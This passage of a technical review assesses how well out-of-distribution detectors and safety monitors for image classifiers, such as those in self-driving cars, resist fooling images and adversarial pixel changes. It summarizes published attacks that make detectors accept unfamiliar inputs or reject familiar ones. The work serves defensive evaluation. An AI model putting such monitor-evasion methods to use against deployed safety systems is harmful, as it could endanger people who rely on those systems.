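### Retraining on the fooling images

An obvious remedy is to collect fooling images, give them their own class and retrain the network. Results have been mixed since the first attempt. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 patterned images to ImageNet as a 1,001st class, and the median confidence that a new search for fooling images could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, 15 rounds of the same process did not help. The team suspected that the patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

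Kumano and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network four times on black-based images. It then recognized every such image held back from training, so it would have looked like a perfect detector in an ordinary test. New attacks still succeeded 19% of the time, down from 99% originally, and 75% of the time when the target was "car". The success rate returned to 99% when the attackers switched from a black background to a white one.

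SPOOF's developers retrained each network with 10,000 fooling images, then allowed the attack 150,000 submissions per class because the networks' confidence was still rising at 50,000. Median confidence reached 99.7% on ResNet-50 and 99.99% on ViT-B/16, with 1.74% and 2.95% of pixels changed. Both medians are higher than before retraining, but the attack also had three times as many submissions, so they do not show that retraining made the networks easier to fool. Retraining slowed the attack, but the developers retrained only the last layer, so the networks still extracted the same features from each image. Retraining a whole network might work better.

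### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that many networks, including most convolutional networks built from ReLU units, become more confident as images become less like anything they have seen.

The proof scales an image x by multiplying all its pixel values by a growing number α. As in the argument by Shamir and colleagues, each class score changes at a fixed rate until a ReLU unit switches, and these switches divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. The regions are convex, so the scaled image, which moves in a straight line as α grows, can never return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one. There, each class score changes at a constant rate, so the class with the highest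 rate overtakes the others and its lead increases without limit.

Suppose that in this last region the score for "truck" is 3α and the score for "ship" is α + 4. At α = 2 the scores are equal, and each class gets 50%. At α = 4 truck leads by 4, so softmax gives it 98.2%, and at α = 6 it leads by 8 and gets 99.97%. The theorem holds for almost every starting image, provided only that no two classes have exactly the same rates in a region.

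Common adjustments such as temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a fixed number before softmax, do not help, because the confidence still climbs towards the same limit, only more slowly. But some classifiers avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those examples. For neural networks more generally, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence.

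The theorem doesn't explain SPOOF, because it requires pixel values that can grow without limit, whereas a camera's stop at full brightness. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, and also tested images within the valid range. They multiplied random noise until each of four ordinary networks was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of between 1.5 and 28, depending on the network. They then moved the values back into the valid range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence. This experiment suggests that overconfidence is common among valid images too, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem also doesn't cover the attention layers of ViT-B/16, the network that SPOOF fooled most easily.

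### What gets past a confidence threshold

A monitor that rejects images below 95% confidence would accept the typical SPOOF image on all three networks. A 99% threshold would stop the typical image on the two convolutional networks, at least until the attacker made more submissions, but not on the transformer. It would also reject more ordinary photographs. A high confidence score is therefore poor evidence that an image shows anything.

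A nearly blank image is very different from a road scene. SPOOF's attacker supplies the entire image, and nothing in a black canvas supports a competing label. In a photograph of a pedestrian, thousands of pixels support the right label, and the attacker would have to outweigh them and then make the network nearly certain of the wrong one. The same search could start from a photograph, but SPOOF's developers didn't try this, so we don't know how many pixels it would have to change. A car could also detect a nearly black frame with a few lines of code that count dark pixels. Kumano and colleagues accept that a simple filter would remove their images, but doubt that anyone could write filters for every kind of unnatural image.

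SPOOF's developers did not test a dedicated OOD detector either. The extra class in the retrained networks is the nearest thing to one. Even a dedicated detector might not reject a nearly blank picture. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) tested detectors on similarly crude inputs, simple synthetic images of the sort a camera fault might produce. Surprisingly many did poorly, especially some that did well on natural photographs.

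Kumano and colleagues argued that detectors which examine a network's internal features cannot work against sparse fooling images, because they found that the images' features in the second-to-last layer of VGG-16 were close to those of real photographs of the target class. But they judged this from a plot that reduced the features to two dimensions, which can hide large differences, and they did not test such a detector.

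Detectors have often beaten a confidence threshold when tested on unrecognizable images. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) replaced softmax with OpenMax, a layer that also estimates the probability that an image belongs to no known class. OpenMax did better than a softmax threshold on a test that included thousands of fooling and unfamiliar images. But *Adversarial Robustness* (2017) showed that OpenMax was just as vulnerable as softmax to images that imitate the class averages OpenMax uses for comparison.

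*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reports a similar pattern with large changes across whole CIFAR-10 images. At the largest changes, five volunteers recognized about 8% of the images, while a ResNet-18 network kept the original label with almost full confidence. A confidence threshold flagged none of these images, but a detector that measures how far the network's internal features lie from those of training images flagged all of them until Borji included that distance in the attack.

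## Reversing the verdict of out-of-distribution scores

Borji evaded a feature-distance detector by including its score in the attack. The same approach works on many OOD detectors because they derive their scores from values the classifier computes, and anyone who has the network can calculate how each pixel affects the score. Most experiments of this kind let the attacker change every pixel slightly. These experiments show how fragile the scores are, but they are only indirect evidence about the 2020 claim, which concerns a few pixels.

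### What the detectors compute

The simplest OOD score is the confidence score:

S = max(p_1, p_2, …, p_k)

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives an image scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the largest probability is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67, and a detector with a threshold of 0.9 rejects the image. If an attacker raises only the first score, from 2 to 5, its exponential becomes 148.4, the largest probability rises to 0.98, and the detector accepts the image.

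The energy score uses the same exponentials but doesn't divide by their sum:

E = −log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_k)]

For energy, a high value means that the image is unfamiliar. In the example, the energy falls from −2.41 to −5.02, so the attacker's change makes the image look more familiar by this measure too. The two scores can disagree because energy depends on the overall level of the class scores, while softmax depends only on the gaps between them. Class scores of 5, 4 and 3 again give a largest probability of 0.67, but an energy of −5.41.

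The Mahalanobis distance ignores the class scores and uses features, the values in an earlier layer of the network. The developers run the training images through the network and compute the mean feature vector μ_c for each class c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around these means and how they vary together. For a new image with features f, the distance to class c (strictly, its square) is

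D_c = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

and the score is the smallest of these distances. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each difference by the variation that is normal in that direction. Take two unrelated features with variances of 100 and 1. An image that lies 10 units from the nearest class mean along the first feature scores 10²/100 = 1, while one that lies 10 units away along the second scores 100. Large movements therefore cost little in directions where the training images already vary a lot.

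The relative Mahalanobis distance is a variant that subtracts D_0 from the distance to the nearest class. D_0 is the distance to the mean of all the training images, with both the mean and the covariance matrix computed without regard to class. If two images are both at a distance of 60 from their nearest class, but D_0 is 55 for the first and 20 for the second, their relative scores are 5 and 40. The first image scores lower because most of what makes it unusual is unrelated to the classes, and subtracting D_0 discounts that.

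All these scores have gradients with respect to the pixels. An attacker can move each colour value slightly in the direction that lowers the score, recompute the gradient and repeat, while keeping the total change within a set limit.

### Accepting the strange and rejecting the familiar

The attacker can also push a score the other way. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both directions with a system that recognizes traffic signs. In one case, the camera captures a mailbox. A faint change to the image makes the detector accept it, and the classifier, which has no mailbox class, labels it a stop sign. In the other, the camera captures a real stop sign, and a faint change makes the detector reject it.

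Accepting the mailbox is directly unsafe because a wrong label then passes the monitor and reaches the planning software. The mailbox is also an easier target than a familiar object, because the classifier has no correct label for it and the attacker only has to lower the OOD score.

Rejecting the stop sign discards a correct answer. If a rejection makes the car slow down or consult a backup, the system loses some availability (the car may brake needlessly, for example). Chen and colleagues consider this error severe as well, and it would be if the software responded to a rejection by ignoring the sign. But engineers can design a sensible response to a rejection, which they can't do when the detector fails to raise an alarm.

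### The smallest step an image file can record

Chen and colleagues trained a 100-layer convolutional network, DenseNet, on one collection of familiar images at a time: CIFAR-10, the similar 100-class collection CIFAR-100, and German traffic signs. They measured how well several detectors separated each collection from six others, including textures and indoor scenes. The attacker knew the network's weights and could shift every colour value by at most 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

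The attack took ten steps. Against softmax-based detectors, it altered unfamiliar images to concentrate the predicted probability on fewer classes and altered familiar images to spread it evenly. Against the Mahalanobis detector, which combined distances from several layers, it followed the gradient of the detector's output. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the six collections.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | Traffic signs, unaltered | Traffic signs, 1/255 | Traffic signs, 4/255 |
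|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| ODIN | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.99 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

ODIN refines the softmax score by changing each image slightly to raise the network's confidence, then dividing the class scores by 1,000 before applying softmax. Outlier exposure trains the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes on a large collection of miscellaneous pictures, then uses the softmax score as usual.

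An AUROC of 0.10 is far worse than guessing, because it means that in nine pairs out of ten the detector rated the altered unfamiliar image as more familiar than the altered familiar one. The traffic-sign detectors were less affected by changes of 1/255, perhaps because signs are uniform, but at 4/255 the AUROC of three of the four fell sharply. On CIFAR-10, all four detectors had an AUROC below 0.03 at 4/255.

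Most real attacks would do less damage than these figures show, because the attack here altered both images in every pair. The toy example used earlier to explain AUROC shows the difference. The familiar images scored 1, 2, 3 and 6 and the OOD images 4, 5, 7 and 8, so 14 of the 16 pairs were in the right order. If an attacker can move any score by 2.2, lowering only the OOD scores leaves 9 pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 0.56. Raising the familiar scores as well leaves 5, an AUROC of 0.31. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) also reports attacks on both sets, but describes altering only one of them as "more reasonable in practice".

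An attacker does not always need the network's weights. *ATOM* (2020), by the same five researchers as the DenseNet study, describes an attack that needs only the detector's output. The attack makes 75 versions of each unfamiliar image using ordinary corruptions, then submits the one the detector scores as most familiar. Both papers also propose training methods to make detectors more resistant.

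### Larger networks and ensembles

DenseNet is a small network by current standards, and a better one might have produced more stable scores. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested this with a large vision transformer pretrained on a huge image collection and then adapted to CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, which shares no classes with CIFAR-100 but looks similar, so the two are hard to tell apart. People reach an AUROC of about 0.96 on this task, and the transformer with the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.98.

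Fort altered only the unfamiliar images, which makes these results easier to interpret. The attack followed the gradient of each detector's score for 30 steps on 128 images. The table shows the AUROC before the attack and when the largest change to any colour value was 1/255.

| Detector | Unaltered | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.41 |
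| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, using class names | 0.95 | below 0.10 |

In one example, an image of an aeroplane had a Mahalanobis score of about 2,800, typical of the unfamiliar images. An almost invisible change lowered the score to about 600, well inside the familiar range. Raising a score was just as easy. A photograph of a crab, one of the CIFAR-100 classes, went from about 1,000 to 2,800.

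The relative distance lost the least, but its advantage might shrink under a better-tuned attack, since this one was basic and used an arbitrarily chosen step size. The advantage was also much smaller when the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. These look nothing like CIFAR-100 images, and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Even on this easy task, a change of only 1/255 lowered that AUROC to 0.34 and the relative distance's from 0.97 to 0.43.

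Averaging the scores of two networks helped. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC under attack was 0.56 and 0.55 for the separate networks and 0.69 for the average. With the relative distance, it was 0.70 and 0.69 for the separate networks and 0.79 for the average. Fort attacked the averaged score directly, so the improvement doesn't depend on the attacker overlooking one of the networks. But 0.79 is still far below the 0.98 that the pair achieved on unaltered images. (The paper gives this drop as 9.05 percentage points, but its figures make it 19.05.)

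Image size made an even bigger difference. The transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so the software enlarges each 32 by 32 picture. The attacks in the table altered the enlarged version. When Fort altered the small original instead, with the same limit of 1/255, the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. The enlarged picture has 144 times as many pixels, which plausibly makes it easier to find a harmful combination of faint changes. A camera in a car records far more than 32 by 32 pixels, so the larger drop in the table is more relevant.

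### Attacks that ignore the detector

In all these experiments, the attacker targeted the detector. Other tests use images altered only to change the classifier's label. These are weaker tests of a detector because the changes are not designed to move the OOD score in a particular direction, but many detectors still fail them.

Chen and colleagues ran such a test with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that works like PGD0 but can change every pixel. With changes of at most 1/255, PGD cut the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 25%. With each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the softmax detector rejected 11% of the altered images, the Mahalanobis detector 7% and ODIN 4%. Detectors set this way also reject 5% of unaltered images, so most of the alarms were no more than the usual false ones.

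Chen and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour. By their definition, a photograph of a cat with imperceptible noise belongs with the familiar images because it still shows a cat. The definition is reasonable, but it leaves a safety engineer with a network that misclassifies most of its inputs and a monitor that accepts nearly all of them.

The broadest test of this kind covers 16 detectors that developers can add to a trained classifier without retraining it. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and two other datasets. They used PGD, with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, DeepFool, which SparseFool runs first, and a version of PGD that changes one square region by any amount. The region was 8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 60 by 60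 on ImageNet, about 6% and 7% of the image. The table gives four detectors' AUROC for telling altered images from ordinary ones.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | CIFAR-10, region | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool | ImageNet, region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Energy | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
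| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

On ImageNet, the softmax and energy scores make PGD images look more familiar than nearly all real photographs, because PGD continues to alter an image after its label has changed. A detector that also rejected implausibly familiar images would catch them, at least until attackers adapted by stopping sooner. DeepFool stops sooner, so its images lie close to the decision boundary, where confidence is low, and the softmax score detects them better. By contrast, the Mahalanobis distance catches PGD images on ImageNet but is no better than chance on DeepFool images.

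The near-perfect result for the Mahalanobis distance came from testing it against PGD, which targeted only the label. When Chen et al. and Fort targeted the distance itself, changes of 1/255 were enough to bring the AUROC below 0.5. Those experiments used other networks and images, so they don't prove that the ImageNet detector would fail in the same way, but its score against PGD is no evidence that it would withstand such an attack.

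Lorenz and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 detectors performs adequately. They recommend that developers test every new detector against at least one strong attack on the classifier. They put adaptive attacks last on their list of recommended tests and doubt that withstanding such attacks should be the ultimate goal for OOD detectors, which developers mostly build to handle natural changes.

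### Detectors that compare images with words

Many newer OOD detectors use CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. CLIP can measure how similar an image is to any phrase, so a user can define the familiar classes by typing their names. In the test above, Fort also supplied names for the unfamiliar classes. The score was the highest similarity to a familiar name minus the highest similarity to an unfamiliar one. This detector started at 0.95 without training on the images, but it lost more under attack than the other detectors.

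Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, attacked maximum concept matching, a detector that needs only the names of the familiar classes. It applies softmax to the similarities between an image and those names, then takes the largest value. Their first attack alters a familiar image to move its CLIP features as far as possible from their original values. The attacker doesn't have to know which classes the target system uses, or even which version of CLIP.

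These attacks could change pixel values by up to 16/255, much more than Fort's. On photographs of pets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of unaltered images, the detector rejected 99% of altered images when the attacker had the target network (the largest of the six versions attacked this way). When the attacker used two other versions instead, the detector still rejected 96% on average. On a task with 100 ImageNet classes, that average was 67%. Random noise of the same strength had very little effect.

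Inkawhich and colleagues count these rejections as detector failures because the images still show pets. But the 99% attack also reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.2%, so almost every rejected image was also misclassified, and a safety monitor is meant to reject such images. This method would be of little use to an attacker who wants to cause an accident.

Their second attack causes the more dangerous error, making the detector accept images it should reject. It adjusts random noise over 500 steps until the image's features lie close to those of a chosen class name. When the attacker had the target network, the detector accepted every one of these images and, on average, scored them as more familiar than real photographs. When the attacker used other versions of CLIP instead, the detector accepted 69% on the pet task and 83% on a task with 20 ImageNet classes. The images contain some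 structure but do not pass for photographs. In this they resemble SPOOF's fooling images, although the attacker here changes the whole image.

CLIP-based scores cope much better with blur and random noise than with optimized attacks. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) found that the AUROC stayed largely stable under blur and most kinds of random noise. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered it more at high intensities, though often only moderately. Rephrasing the class descriptions sometimes reduced performance substantially. The noise findings are compatible with the attack results because the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out, whereas an attack chooses changes whose effects add up.

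Newer results give no sign that CLIP itself has become harder to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports that whole-image attacks cut the ImageNet accuracy of three CLIP models from 62–70% to zero. It measured label accuracy, not OOD scores, but maximum concept matching calculates its score from the same similarities that determine the label.

Some researchers have therefore turned from detecting unfamiliar content to detecting manipulation. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare each image with a fixed set of general phrases that are separate from the class names. From the similarities they derive a profile, which covers:

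- how strongly the image responds to each of seven broad categories of phrase;
- whether related phrases get similar responses;
- how far the responses lie from those of clean training images, using a Mahalanobis distance;
- how much the responses shift when the image undergoes a slight transformation.

A small neural network learns to distinguish the profiles of clean and attacked examples. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report strong results on attacks that the detector was trained on and lower but still substantial performance on new ones.

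*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses no attacked examples. It separates clean from altered images for most attacks, but struggles most with DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. This kind of detector relies on traces left by the attack, and an attacker who knows the detector can try to reduce them.

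### Tests with few altered pixels

Apart from the square regions, these experiments made small changes across whole photographs. A rough calculation suggests when the results might carry over to changes in only a few pixels. Suppose an OOD score responded to each pixel at a fixed rate, however large the change. Shifting all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 equals the total change from shifting about four pixels across their full range. Concentrating that total on the four most influential pixels would move the score at least as far. For a 384 by 384 image, it would take about 580 pixels.

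By this reasoning, a few pixels might well defeat a detector on thumbnails, while a larger image would take hundreds. But the assumption is generous, because many pixels can't move by the full range in the required direction. A mid-grey pixel, for example, can only move half that far. The developers of GRS also found that predictions from gradients are often wrong for large changes. They were studying class scores, from which several OOD scores are computed. Only an experiment could show how many pixels are needed.

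One earlier result does count as such an experiment, because the largest softmax probability is an OOD score. A threshold of 0.9 would reject the plain black image that Kumano and colleagues started from, but accept most of their versions with five altered pixels. Here a few pixels reverse the verdict, but only for the simplest score, a tiny image and a blank starting point.

Detectors built to find manipulated images have done well against few-pixel attacks. Such attacks tend to scatter altered pixels across the picture, and *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses this pattern to detect them. Its detector compares the image with a processed copy in which the altered pixels have lost their influence. On CIFAR-10, it caught 97.1% of images from one few-pixel attack and 99.7% from another, with a low false-alarm rate. A detector trained on just one of the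 attacks also worked on the other.

*USAD* (2026), a statistical method for detecting attacked images, was designed for small changes across the whole image, but it also detected essentially all of the test images with 10, 20, 50 or 100 altered pixels. Together, the two studies suggest that few-pixel changes are easy to detect when the attack is designed only to fool a classifier. They do not show how well either detector would work against an attacker who was also trying to avoid detection. Neither detector is the kind of OOD score discussed in the 2020 paper.

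The closest test of ordinary OOD scores on photographs comes from Lorenz and colleagues, who altered square regions of images. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who could repaint 64 adjacent pixels changed the label of 68% of the images. With thresholds that accept 95% of ordinary images, the best of the 16 detectors missed 76% of the altered ones, and the worst missed 98%. These figures may include images whose label the attack failed to change. But 64 pixels is several times what the best few-pixel attacks need on CIFAR-10, and here too the attack targeted only the label.

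Small marks can escape OOD detectors even when nobody is trying to hide them. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods on images with local flaws, such as ink on photographs of skin. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the skin lesions the network had learned to examine, than for black ink. According to the researchers, such gaps arise because the distance gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot, and colour changes tend to lie along these directions. An attacker might exploit this weighting by carefully choosing the colours of a few pixels, but the study did not test that.

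A non-exhaustive literature search found no experiment that optimized a change of a few pixels in a photograph to defeat an energy, Mahalanobis or CLIP-based score. The 2020 paper asserts that a few pixels can "often" defeat methods of this kind. The published evidence instead firmly supports the claim that faint changes to every pixel often defeat OOD detectors. The few-pixel claim is plausible for small images, but it remains a conjecture for scores other than softmax.

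## Monitors that reconstruct the image or check internal activations

The energy, Mahalanobis and CLIP scores come from networks that classify images. The OOD detector in Jha and colleagues' 2020 paper uses a separate network, a variational autoencoder, and rejects images that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. Engineers have tried autoencoder monitors in prototypes for automatic braking, and *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes their use in a prototype for taxiing aircraft.

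### Compressing and rebuilding an image

The encoder in an autoencoder compresses the image into a code of perhaps a few dozen numbers, or even just two, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Developers train the two together to make the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original.

In a variational autoencoder, the encoder maps each image to a range of plausible codes instead of a single code, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a code drawn at random from this range. Training also keeps the ranges close to a standard bell curve, so that similar codes produce similar images.

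The usual measure of the difference between an image and its reconstruction is the mean squared error, although Jha and colleagues mention the Mahalanobis distance as an option. If pixel values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 are reconstructed as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the squared differences are 0.01, 0 and 0.04, and their mean is about 0.017.

The monitor works only if the autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images worse than familiar ones. Training doesn't penalize good copies of unfamiliar images, so the autoencoder can also rebuild those well, a failure that *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls "outlier reconstruction". Minimizing the error on training examples also doesn't ensure that the error rises steadily as inputs become less probable under the training distribution, as it ideally would. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test framework for OOD detectors, warns against treating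 the reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is wrong.

### Near-perfect copies of unfamiliar inputs

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, proved that some autoencoders make perfect copies of inputs that lie as far from the training data as one likes. Two dimensions are enough to see why. Suppose that the training points lie near the origin and close to the line y = x. An autoencoder with a one-number code can serve them well by computing

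c = (x + y)/2

and rebuilding the point as (c, c), which projects every point onto the line. The training point (0.3, 0.1) has the code 0.2 and comes back as (0.2, 0.2), with a mean squared error of 0.01. The point (3, −3) comes back as (0, 0), with an error of 9, so the monitor rightly rejects it. But (100, 100) has the code 100 and comes back as (100, 100), with no error at all. No threshold can reject this point and still accept (0.3, 0.1).

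The same happens with more dimensions. A fully trained linear autoencoder keeps the directions along which the training data vary most and discards the rest. It rebuilds every point in the flat space spanned by those directions without error, however far the point is from the training data.

Most autoencoders are not linear, but Bouman and Heskes show that a simple one with ReLU units fails on the same diagonal data. They expect similar failures in larger ReLU networks, which become linear far enough from the training data, as in the proof by Hein and colleagues about confidence. The encoder and decoder may not match perfectly there, so the error may rise again at some distance. In small experiments, networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, had no distant regions of low error, but they did have a region of low error between two clusters of training points.

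No photograph corresponds to a point like (100, 100), because pixel values have a maximum. Bouman and Heskes therefore tested an autoencoder that was trained on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7 and compressed each image to two numbers. They mapped the reconstruction error across the possible two-number codes, found a low-error area away from the training digits and decoded a point in it. The image shares some features with the three digits but resembles none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any familiar digit was 8.47, about 600 times as high. A second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its error on real digits was at least 1.61.

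Neither network could have learned to copy every image indiscriminately, the cause some researchers had proposed for such failures, because the code held only two numbers. The problem appeared in only some training runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. Sometimes a low-error region disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. A developer who tests only on familiar images can't tell whether a particular autoencoder has such a region. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for one, using an optimized attack when the code is too large to map.

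These images are more like SPOOF's than like an altered road scene, because the decoder generates every pixel. They show that a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an input is familiar, but not that changing a few pixels of a photograph can produce a low error.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure by considering everything an autoencoder can rebuild. Suppose familiar inputs come in two kinds, multiples of (1, 0, 0) and multiples of (0, 1, 0). A linear autoencoder that rebuilds both kinds must also rebuild their sums, such as (1, 1, 0), which belongs to neither. A nonlinear network could rebuild only the two lines, but ordinary training does not require it to. Similarly, an autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 may also rebuild a 1. Making the code smaller can cause the opposite error, because the network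 may lose details that distinguish one kind of familiar image from another, and the monitor will then reject images it should accept.

To fix this, Yamaç and colleagues also train on disturbed copies of familiar images. The training pulls each reconstruction towards the clean original and pushes it at least a set distance away from the disturbed version. They report better detection on standard benchmarks and on kinds of image degradation absent from training. Their mathematical guarantee covers only disturbances close to those sampled in training, so an attacker could look for a different kind of change.

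### Changing a frame one pixel wide

In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) attacked autoencoder monitors by altering existing images. They trained each autoencoder on a single class, such as the digit 8, and tested it on equal numbers of images from that class and from others. The attacker had the autoencoder's weights and used the gradient of the reconstruction error to raise the error for familiar images and lower it for unfamiliar ones.

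One of the attacks could change only the outermost ring of pixels. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, so the ring contained 32² − 30² = 124 pixels, about 12% of the image. Each value in the ring could change by up to 160/255 on MNIST, 120/255 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 80/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the ten classes in each dataset.

| Images | Unaltered, no defence | Frame altered, no defence | Frame altered, with defence |
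|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.636 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.892 | 0.112 | 0.605 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.550 | 0.035 | 0.244 |

On MNIST, the frame made a good detector rank almost every pair of images in the wrong order. The drop on CIFAR-10 matters less in practice because that detector was barely better than guessing before the attack.

As in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, these figures combine the two kinds of error because the attacker altered both familiar and unfamiliar images. Lo and colleagues measured them separately for an attack that changes the whole image slightly. On MNIST, altering only the familiar digits cut the AUROC from 0.964 to 0.167, while altering only the unfamiliar digits cut it to 0.939. The attacker could easily make the monitor reject a familiar digit but had great difficulty causing the more dangerous error of accepting an unfamiliar one. On Fashion-MNIST,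 the AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.284 when the attacker altered familiar images and to 0.788 when it altered unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of alteration worked, giving AUROCs of 0.111 and 0.332 respectively.

The frame may work in much the same way on digits. In the examples Lo and colleagues show, the undefended autoencoder could no longer rebuild familiar digits recognizably when the frame was altered at full strength. The AUROC of 0.014 is not the rate at which unfamiliar digits go undetected.

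The defence, called PrincipaLS, restricts what the decoder receives. The encoder's output is a small grid with a long list of features at each position. PrincipaLS reduces each list to one number, then describes the whole grid as a mixture of eight patterns learned from familiar images. An attacker can therefore influence the rebuilt image only through eight numbers. The decoder then tends to rebuild every image as the familiar class. If that class is the digit 8, both an 8 and a 3 are rebuilt as an 8, so the error is low for the 8 and high for the 3.

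Lo and colleagues combine this with adversarial training against small whole-image changes. On MNIST, the combination recovered about two thirds of the AUROC lost to the frame, while adversarial training alone raised the AUROC only to 0.155. The defended CIFAR-10 detector still did worse than random guessing. The combination also did poorly on photographs of manufactured objects with defects (0.164) and on surveillance video (0.051). SOAP, a defence that tries to clean each image before scoring it, did better against the frame on these two datasets, with AUROCs of 0.456 and 0.181.

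PrincipaLS made detection worse when the attacker altered only the unfamiliar MNIST digits, which the combined figures do not show. AUROC fell from 0.939 without the defence to 0.881 with it. Lo and colleagues attribute this to the adversarial training, which used altered versions of familiar images only. This is a bad tradeoff for a safety monitor, because the defence reduces false alarms under attack but makes it easier to get an unfamiliar image accepted.

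The frame experiment used an ordinary autoencoder. Lo and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder, the type named in the 2020 claim, only against whole-image changes. On MNIST, these changes reduced its AUROC from 0.979 to 0.087, so the variational design gave little protection by itself. The defence raised the AUROC back to 0.739.

### How much a few pixels can add to the error

The frame experiment is closer to the 2020 claim than most tests of OOD detectors are, because 88% of the pixels stay the same. But 124 pixels are more than ten times as many as the best attacks need to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The experiment also had no classifier, so the attacker never had to make one image produce both a wrong label and a low reconstruction error.

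If the original photograph's reconstruction error is well below the monitor's threshold, an attacker who changes only a few pixels may only need to keep the error from rising above it. The mean squared error averages over every value in the image, and each value contributes between 0 and 1 before averaging. Changing five pixels of a CIFAR-10 image affects 15 of its 3,072 values, which by themselves can add at most 15/3,072, or about 0.005. Changing fifty pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph can add at most 150/150,528, or about 0.001.

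These limits don't include any change in how the autoencoder rebuilds the other pixels, which could be large. Whether 0.001 is enough to cross the threshold also depends on how much the error varies between ordinary photographs. Still, the calculation makes the few-pixel claim plausible for this type of monitor, especially on large images, where a few dots hardly affect the average error. A monitor that scored only the worst-rebuilt pixels would be more sensitive to the dots, but probably also to harmless fine detail that the autoencoder blurs.

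### Recording the normal range of activations

Another kind of monitor checks the values inside the classifier as it processes an image. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) run the training images through the network and record the smallest and largest output of each unit in a chosen layer, separately for each class. When the network labels a new image, the monitor rejects the label if any unit's output lies outside its range for that class.

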